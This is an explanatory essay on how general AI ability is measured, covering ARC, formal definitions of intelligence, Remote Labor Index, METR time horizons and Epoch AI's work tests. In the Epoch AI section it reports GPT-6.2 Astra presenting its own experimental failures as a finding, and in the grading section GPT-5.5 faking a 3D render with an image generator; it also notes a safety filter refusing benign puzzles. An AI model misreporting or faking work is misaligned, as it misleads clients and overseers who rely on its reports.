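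The five best of 18 models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The same five averaged 86% on a stricter score, which requires a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Some of the drop from about 97% on a single try to 86% on consistency is inevitable, so it need not indicate a hidden weakness. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would answer four questions correctly on all four tries only 61% of the time. A score of 86% therefore suggests that errors cluster on particular questions. The stricter score also separates the top models better, since they differ by 12 points on consistency but only two on a single try.

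The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once and the failure would look absurd to people, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks. The results still help show where models fail. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) used 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily and found similar weaknesses. On text, the gap between people and models has largely closed. Nine people averaged 84% on SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions, but its makers have crossed out their claim that people outperform every model.

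### Missing understanding or an unfamiliar interface

A model can fail these tests because it doesn't understand the task or because the interface interferes. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro's failure on the disguised block problems didn't show whether it could plan, because it refused to attempt any of them. Its safety filter had classified them as potentially dangerous, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain".

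The interface may also have lowered the models' scores a lot in Animal-AI. The children could adjust their movements continuously, but a model saw nothing until it had finished a command, so it could rotate halfway round without seeing a ball to one side. Its instructions also prohibited rotations of less than 25 degrees, although the game allowed rotations of 6 degrees. An agent that is 10 degrees off course will pass about 3.5 times its own width from the centre of a ball 20 units away. Mecattaf and colleagues noticed that models often narrowly missed in this way. A model could correct its course, but it had only 30 turns per task.

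The children did not play by typing commands and looking at one still picture at a time. If they had and still won easily, the case that the machines lack understanding would be much stronger.

One way to separate the explanations is to change the interface while keeping the task the same. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), models had to solve mazes from pictures. GPT-5.5 solved 15% with reasoning switched off and 92% with a low level of reasoning, so the first score badly understated what it could do. The translation key for GPT-4 was the same kind of experiment, but its low score barely changed. *From Pixels to BFS* also warns that solving a maze picture doesn't prove that a model plans visually, since it can convert the picture to text and search the text step by step.

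Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 4% of the mazes, with or without extra reasoning, although it ranked near the top of the benchmark index that Mitropolsky and colleagues used. Its successor, Opus 4.7, solved about 30%. Because Opus 4.6 is otherwise a strong model, its low score seems more likely to come from difficulty reading the picture than from a general inability to plan. Giving it the same mazes as text would test this.

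## ARC and the ability to learn new tasks

The planning program Fast Downward solves block puzzles perfectly because people built planning into it, and it can do almost nothing else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that high scores on single tasks are generally misleading evidence of broader ability. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns tasks it wasn't prepared for, so he published a set of coloured-grid puzzles called ARC.

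Language models did poorly on the original puzzles for about five years, but they have improved faster on the later versions. When the third version came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By September one model had scored 99.9%, although it scored only 62.7% when the test software kept less of the model's earlier reasoning.

### Skill and its price

Chollet thought people trust skill as a sign of intelligence because of how humans acquire it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a good player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A chess program, however, may have got its skill from programmers who wrote the strategy, or from far more practice games than any person could play. If developers can use unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, they can give a program as much skill as they like, and its score won't show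 how much of either they used.

He therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. The definition has four main quantities besides skill itself. Scope is the range of tasks under consideration. Priors are the useful knowledge a system has before it starts a task, and experience is the useful information it gains through practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond that practice. It is zero if the simplest program that handles the practice cases also handles the test. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes

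skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the measure averages this over all the tasks in the scope.

Suppose two systems become equally good at a new card game. Each starts with 20 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 30 more units from practice and the other needs 4,980. The totals are 50 and 5,000, so the first system is a hundred times as efficient. Comparing only how well they play would not show this difference.

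### Legg and Hutter's sum over environments

An older formal definition has no such charge for preparation. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter boiled some 70 published definitions down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as Chollet recounts. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turns that phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every μ in *E*

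Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. *E* is the set of all environments μ that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total is never more than 1. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ. An environment with a 5-bit program gets a weight of 1/32, and one with a 20-bit program gets a weight of about one millionth.

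Nobody can calculate this number, because there are infinitely many environments and finding even one value of *K* means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and a result going back to Turing's 1936 work implies that no general method can identify them all. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". A computer can produce better and better estimates of it, but can't determine how close they are.

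The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects that justification. Suppose only three environments existed, with programs of 5, 10 and 20 bits. An agent that got all the reward in the simplest and none in the others would score 0.0313. An agent that got 90% of the reward in the simplest and all of it in the other two would score 0.0291, even though it is more capable in any ordinary sense.

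Legg and Hutter's agent has to learn, since nobody tells it how an environment works. But a great deal of built-in knowledge simply raises its score, whereas Chollet's definition divides by that knowledge. Like Legg and Hutter's, Chollet's definition can't be computed exactly, because it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. ARC is his practical substitute. It is meant to give everyone the same small stock of priors and the same few examples, so that differences in skill should reflect differences in how efficiently they learn.

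### One puzzle, worked through

An ARC puzzle usually shows about three pairs of grids, then a new grid whose partner is missing. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The following puzzle is made up but typical.

In the first pair, the first grid has a blue square outline on a black background. In the second grid, the black cells inside the outline have turned yellow. The rule might be to fill blue squares, or to put yellow in the middle of every shape. The next pair has a lopsided green loop and a straight green line. Yellow fills the loop and the line stays the same, so neither the colour blue nor the square shape matters. The last pair has two red rectangles, one with a cell missing from its side. Only the complete rectangle is filled, so the rule is to colour any fully enclosed area yellow.

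The test grid contains a large pink loop with a gap and a small pink loop without one. The answer is the same grid with only the small loop filled in yellow. The test-taker has to produce every cell correctly.

Solving this puzzle requires understanding what an object is and the difference between inside and outside, which Chollet counts among the "core knowledge" that people have from early in life. It requires no language or facts about the world. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old puzzles shouldn't help.

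### From the first version to the second

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next four years developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score reached only around 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025). Progress came from systems that adapt during the test. In 2024 contestants reached 53.5% by training a model further on each puzzle's examples, and OpenAI's first reasoning models then made large gains by generating long chains of reasoning before answering.

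Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop had by then set up a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, which released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test kept the grids but made the rules harder. A puzzle might combine several rules, apply them in sequence, or use one shape as a symbol that determines what happens to another. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the original ones. Over 400 people tried the new puzzles, and the foundation kept only the ones that at least two people had solved within two attempts (ARC Prize, 2025).

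OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's review of the year. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

### Games without instructions

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the third version, ARC-AGI-3, as the first major change of format since 2019. It consists of simple video games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. In one game, the player has to discover that the grid is a maze with guards and patrols, and what counts as winning. These games resemble a small, hand-picked sample of Legg and Hutter's environments.

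*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) scores each level by comparing the number of actions a player takes with a baseline *h*, roughly the median number among people who finished the level. A system that finishes in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a limit slightly above the human level. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and taking ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a player who matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%.

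When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. A model that matched people on only the first level of every game, which the designers made easy as a tutorial, would have scored 6.7%. The models were therefore failing these levels or completing them very slowly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models.

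The foundation states that humans score 100%, but the designers could keep a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. OpenAI later estimated from the play records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

Most of the selected scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which sometimes lists companies' model families together. "Standard" and "adapted" refer to two harnesses.

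| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
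| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79–81% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's standard score as 79%, while *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives it as 81.2%.

### What the harness lets a model remember

The 7.8% score in July puzzled OpenAI because GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved a long-standing mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and its short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 40 pictures of the grid, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

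OpenAI changed the settings to keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. The same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that uniform settings keep comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish results from both its standard harness, which passes on only the notes a model writes, and a "provider adapter", which uses the memory features that the model's developer designed.

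GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard harness at its highest reasoning setting, and 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning set to "none". The best scores on the two harnesses are 37 points apart, the same as the difference between GPT-4.5's Turing test results with and without a persona prompt.

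The two gaps differ in significance, though. The persona only made GPT-4.5 seem more human, while remembering earlier reasoning helps with nearly any long task, and people who took the test were allowed to remember theirs. The adapted score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do in normal use. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies, but it puts models that rely on private reasoning at a greater disadvantage than models that write good notes. The choice of harness even changes the order of the leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 is about ten points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness and two points behind on the adapted one.

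A harness can also contain much of the solution. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this procedure. But these games are easier than the hidden ones, and anyone can study them while designing a harness. The foundation has released its own harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

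The foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed on three other games. The harness raised the model's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others.

### Better learners or better preparation

The foundation believes that developers trained their models toward the first two versions, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes an example from Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Gemini's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code. This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score, since the public puzzles are available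 online.

The foundation describes how a developer could go much further by having a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then training it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the model would have practised so many of the possible puzzles that any hidden one would be similar to something it had already solved. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't prevent this, because the method doesn't depend on a leak. This makes the problem subtler than the contamination that affected the Winograd schemas.

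In Chollet's terms, such training increases skill by adding experience. The score goes up, but efficiency may go down, and the published percentage shows only the score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, measured by running cost. Vakde argues in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that systems still have room to improve on the puzzles when the amount of training data is taken into account. The project's small model, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on ARC puzzles alone, scored 44% on the first version but only 7% on the second.

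The 2026 contests show how much preparation can achieve. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on a freely available language model, compressed to run without internet access on limited hardware. While playing, it kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. It scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3, which Frieder attributes to many design and training choices, none decisive on its own. According to Faisal, another team won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 73%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which nobody had adapted for the contest, scored about 6% in October. These are different models, so the comparison is loose, but the size of the gap suggests that the contestants' ingenuity accounts for a good part of the result.

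GPT-5.6's results in July also point towards preparation. If its 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 had reflected a general ability to learn new tasks, it should have done much better than 7.8% on the games. The harness explains some of the difference, but even with OpenAI's settings the model scored only 38% on the easier public games. However, exploring a game and remembering what happened may be separate abilities that the grids never tested.

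Preparation is less convincing as a complete explanation of the ARC-AGI-3 results. The hidden games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones, and the designers screened each new game for similarity to earlier ones. Records of GPT-6 Astra's play show that it invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for objects' positions, their interactions and the moves to make next. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, which memorised solutions can't produce in games that are new to the model.

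A model could still have learned how to approach such games in general by practicing on thousands of similar invented ones. The foundation tries to exclude systems built for the test, but it can't inspect how a company trained a model. The models probably became better at learning, and their developers probably also gave them relevant practice, but nobody can tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

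### Chollet's view and his critics

In a Fast Company article reposted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet said he expected the third version to follow the same course as the second, but that it would be harder and more expensive. The foundation had predicted that even a successful machine would need many more actions than a person, but acknowledged in September that Astra had not needed them. It called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not artificial general intelligence (AGI).

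The foundation's definition of AGI makes that refusal easy. It said in 2025 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for humans and hard for machines, so a solved test is a reason to build another. In the same thread, a forum member predicted this cycle, including that Chollet would accuse companies of gaming the test and release ARC-AGI-4. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

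One reasonable argument for repeatedly replacing the test is that the first scores on a new format are the cleanest evidence of how models handle something unfamiliar, because developers have not had time to prepare. But these scores also make models look weaker than they are, since the designers look for tasks that current models fail. In March 2026, anyone who treated the 0.5% score as a measure of general capability would have badly underestimated models that were already writing software and doing advanced mathematics.

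Other critics object to the definition itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all of intelligence. This doubt matters for measuring general capability because general capability includes skills a system acquired slowly and at great expense. An employer hiring a translator cares whether the translations are good, and has little reason to ask how many years the translator spent learning the language. Efficient learning becomes important when the employer needs someone to do work that nobody has done before.

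In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found the model's symbolic notes impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability is. He suspected it would work best where a computer can check the answer, and expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". ARC Prize concedes that its games are very different from such tasks. The games follow fixed rules, each has a definite way to win, and most people who finish one need less than ten minutes.

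## Paid work as the test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which measures the share of human jobs that a machine can do acceptably. Few of these jobs are as well defined as the ARC games.

Researchers now have a partial version of this measure. In October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, and in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. High benchmark scores do not reliably predict performance on this kind of work. Two models that roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index differed by 17 points when people graded their work.

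### The employment test and the Turing-AGI test

An employer has no reason to mark a machine down for doing sums too fast or knowing Finnish, so Cedar would outscore Birch on the employment test. Scoring a machine by the share of jobs it can do also shows partial progress, which a pass-or-fail test can't.

Nilsson's lecture slides list sample occupations, including meeting planner, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. The last two require a capable body, as does Harnad's Total Turing Test. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the employment test as more demanding than one in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree.

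A thousand machines, each built for one job, could together do well on this measure even if none had general ability. Nilsson therefore wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

In January 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a related test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). A machine or a skilled professional would get a computer with a web browser and Zoom, and a judge would set several days of work. For example, the judge might train the test-taker as a call-centre operator and give it feedback as it takes calls. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

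Ng's "Turing-AGI Test" keeps the best feature of Turing's original, the judge's freedom to ask for anything, so developers can't tune a model to the job in advance. Ng would also welcome a contest that every system failed, because that result would reduce the hype about AGI.

The proposal doesn't specify how many jobs a judge should set, and the result could depend heavily on the number. A machine that could do 80% of such jobs would pass four times out of five if the judge set one job, but about one time in ten if the judge set ten and required success at all of them.

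### Buying finished work from freelancers

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses work that someone has already sold instead of a job invented by the judge. The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped categories that required physical labour, such as local photography, and those whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a site's position in search results. They also dropped work that graders couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, which left 43 categories.

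The researchers advertised in each category and hired 358 freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for an average of $41. The researchers also added some projects from elsewhere, then removed any that were incomplete or required talking with a client. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories.

Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. In one, the client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone and delivered as a 3D model with realistic pictures. In another, the freelancer must turn a recorded voiceover into a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private to limit the chance that AI models are trained on them.

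### Would a reasonable client accept it?

Three graders independently compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's, and the majority decides. The AI succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI succeeds. Mazeika and colleagues had tried grading with detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

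The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they would accept the same projects. They rejected nearly everything, and two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers checked every piece of work that passed, which guards against work being wrongly accepted but not against work being wrongly rejected.

At launch the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last of the six agents with 0.8%, or about two. A difference of four projects is too small to rank them reliably, so graders also compared the agents' work in pairs to produce a rating like Arena's, with the professionals' score fixed at 1,000. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 411, so the ratings showed differences even between agents that failed almost every project. But these comparisons were harder to make, and graders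 agreed on only 57% of them, compared with 33% expected by chance.

Many of the failures were basic. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted or unusable files and 36% were incomplete, including one video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, images, writing and simple data graphics.

### The rise to 41.3%

The automation rate rose quickly over the next year. The middle rows of the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last three from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

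| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (at launch) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of this progress came from better harnesses. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety supplied a desktop with over 30 professional programs and allowed up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget per project was $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and $150 for Fable 5 because it cost more to run.

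The automation rate also depends on a threshold for acceptable work, so equal improvements in quality don't raise it equally. Suppose the quality of a model's work varies from project to project along a bell curve. Manus's average project would then fall 1.96 standard deviations below the threshold, given its rate of 2.5%. The gap would be 1.00 for Fable 5, at 15.8%, and 0.22 for Fable 5.2, at 41.3%. On this assumption, average quality improved slightly more between Manus and Fable 5 than between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, although the second step added nearly twice as many percentage points.

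### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures ability without relying on clients' standards. Its time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A later version has 228 tasks, mostly in software, and a program checks the answers. Nguyen and Fithian explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR typically has about four software engineers try each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

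METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β × log₂(*H* / *t*)

where *H* is the time horizon and β measures how fast success falls each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *H*, the right side is zero and *p* is 50%. A computer finds the values of *H* and β that make the actual results most probable.

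For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each of four lengths:

| Human time | Solved | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 of 10 | 88% |
| 1 hour | 6 of 10 | 66% |
| 4 hours | 4 of 10 | 34% |
| 16 hours | 1 of 10 | 12% |

The best fit has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.66. The same curve crosses 80% at about 28 minutes, the more useful number for anyone who needs dependable results.

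The long tasks strongly affect the model's horizon. If the model had solved three of the 16-hour tasks instead of one, its horizon would have been almost three hours.

### Twelve hours, or somewhere between five and 66

GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an early 2026 estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that many of their human completion times are guesses, and that the best models had nearly saturated it. METR stopped adding models to its chart after Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR's update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

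The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between engineers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor too, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same.

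But equal ratios don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The hours also apply only to the kind of task METR uses. Human time is a good measure of difficulty for software tasks but a bad one for freelance work in general. Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon, but it succeeded on only about 4% of Remote Labor Index projects, half of which had taken a professional 11.5 hours or less. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on those projects didn't fall as the human time increased, and if anything rose slightly. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but struggle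 to transcribe a short piece of music. Even so, Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers.

### GDPval and Epoch AI's own jobs

OpenAI's GDPval also has experts compare a model's work with a professional's, but its tasks are narrower. Mazeika and colleagues describe them as tasks that many professions share, such as writing and administration. When GDPval appeared in 2025, Claude Opus did as well as the professional or better in 47.6% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 38.8%, figures that the economics podcast Justified Posteriors discussed with some scepticism. GPT-5 scored only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work, so the results evidently depend heavily on the choice of tasks and the standard for success.

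Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. People graded the results against a list of requirements for each task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that an employer would have rejected or sent back the work on every task, so the score doesn't mean that 65% of the work was finished.

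The models were better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A model can still earn points for doing the rest of such an experiment correctly, but many of those points are of little use to someone who needs a sound result.

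The November round included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on that index, a record at the time. In October, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra had ranked above Fable 5.1 on the index but tied with it on real work.

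The 17-point gap is good but not conclusive evidence that the index misses something. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across the 11 tasks, an average gap of about 17 points would be near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce.

None of the six models tested in November met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. But the result partly reflects how the tasks were selected, since a test that drops each task once a model masters it will contain only tasks that models have not mastered. Epoch AI had earlier removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at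 the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

### The return of the judge

Most of these tests depend on people's opinions, as the Turing test does. For the Remote Labor Index, three graders each spend about 11 minutes on each of 240 projects, a total of about 137 hours of grading for every new model. Running Fable 5 could also cost as much as $36,000 if it used its whole budget on every project. Ng's test would be even more expensive, since each judge would have to design and supervise several days of work.

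The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human graders with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent to match their results for older models, then used it on two new ones. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. Its ranking of the models was still nearly right, so automated grading may be good enough for comparing models but not for measuring how much work they can do.

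GPT-5.5's attempt to redesign a bathroom suggests why the agent graded too generously. The brief asked for realistic pictures of a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude model without surface textures, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from the model. A grader had to open the 3D file to notice, and agents are still poor at operating 3D software. A human grader in a hurry could miss it too.

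This shortcut resembles the ones that worked in conversation tests, since the picture succeeds by looking right. But graders are in a much stronger position than Turing's judges. They can inspect the files and compare them with a professional's version, and whether a client would accept the work doesn't depend on the graders' idea of what a machine is like. Their decisions will become harder as models' mistakes become less obvious.

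### Valuable work and general ability

Every freelance project in the index comes with a brief that a professional has already found sufficient to do the work. The index therefore doesn't test whether an AI can find out what a client wants, or notice that the client has asked for the wrong thing, which is the hard part of many jobs. It also excludes teaching, managing a team, and physical jobs such as Nilsson's cleaner and roofer's helper. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI could succeed on every project and still do worse than people at the work they left out. Ng's test would include training, phone calls and feedback, but like the index, it would take place entirely on a computer.

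Weighting work by its price makes the measure less general, because some abilities sell for more than others. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, including chip design and trading, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%. Choosing fields this way may be sensible for forecasting revenue, but a model that designed chips very well and couldn't help a tenant with a lease would lose no points for it.

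Systems can even rank differently by the value of the projects they complete than by the number. At the launch of the Remote Labor Index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each succeeded on 2.1% of projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the total value, so its successes were mostly on cheap jobs.

Mazeika and colleagues have a good reply to the worry about generality. A calculator could replace people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs they moved on to. They argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without special preparation for the projects in the test, would probably have enough general skill to learn new jobs as they appeared. This is plausible for a system that succeeds on nearly everything, but much less certain for one that scores 41.3%, because its successes could be concentrated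 in a few kinds of work.

Developers could raise the score by training models on thousands of similar commissions. Such practice on ARC might produce little more than skill at puzzles, but a model that has practised making floor plans can make them for paying clients. Practice is therefore more useful here, though it could still make a system look more general than it is. Two systems might each complete 40% of the projects, one almost entirely in audio and web design and the other about equally often in all 23 categories. Their automation rates would be the same, and only the results for each category would show that the second was more general.

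## Ability profiles in place of a single verdict

An ability profile gives a system a separate score for each ability instead of a single total such as an automation rate. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, called for tests of this kind in 2000.

Two research groups produced detailed ability profiles of AI models in 2025. One group rated how much each test question demands and used the ratings to predict which questions a model would get right. The other scored models on ten abilities taken from human psychology and gave GPT-5 a total of 57%. The groups differ on whether machines should be measured against human ability.

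### Beyond the human level

Hernández-Orallo wanted tests to be "non-Boolean, factorial, non-anthropomorphic, computational and meaningful". A non-Boolean test measures degrees rather than pass or fail, a factorial test measures several abilities separately, and a non-anthropomorphic test doesn't use humans as the reference point. "Computational" means that testers treat intelligence as a kind of information processing, and "meaningful" means that they know what they are measuring. He proposed building questions from the mathematics of short programs, an approach that Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's definition later shared.

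Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, found that researchers had made "very limited" practical use of such tests, although he lists six papers and a workshop with titles the same as or close to "Beyond the Turing Test".

He also explains why comparisons with people stop working once machines outperform them. One program scored the maximum 999,990 points in the video game Pac-Man, about four times the best human score and 64 times the average. Neither ratio measures how much better the program plays, because the game's points are arbitrary. In one picture-recognition test, people decide which answers are correct, so a program can beat the average person only by agreeing more often with the people who labelled the pictures.

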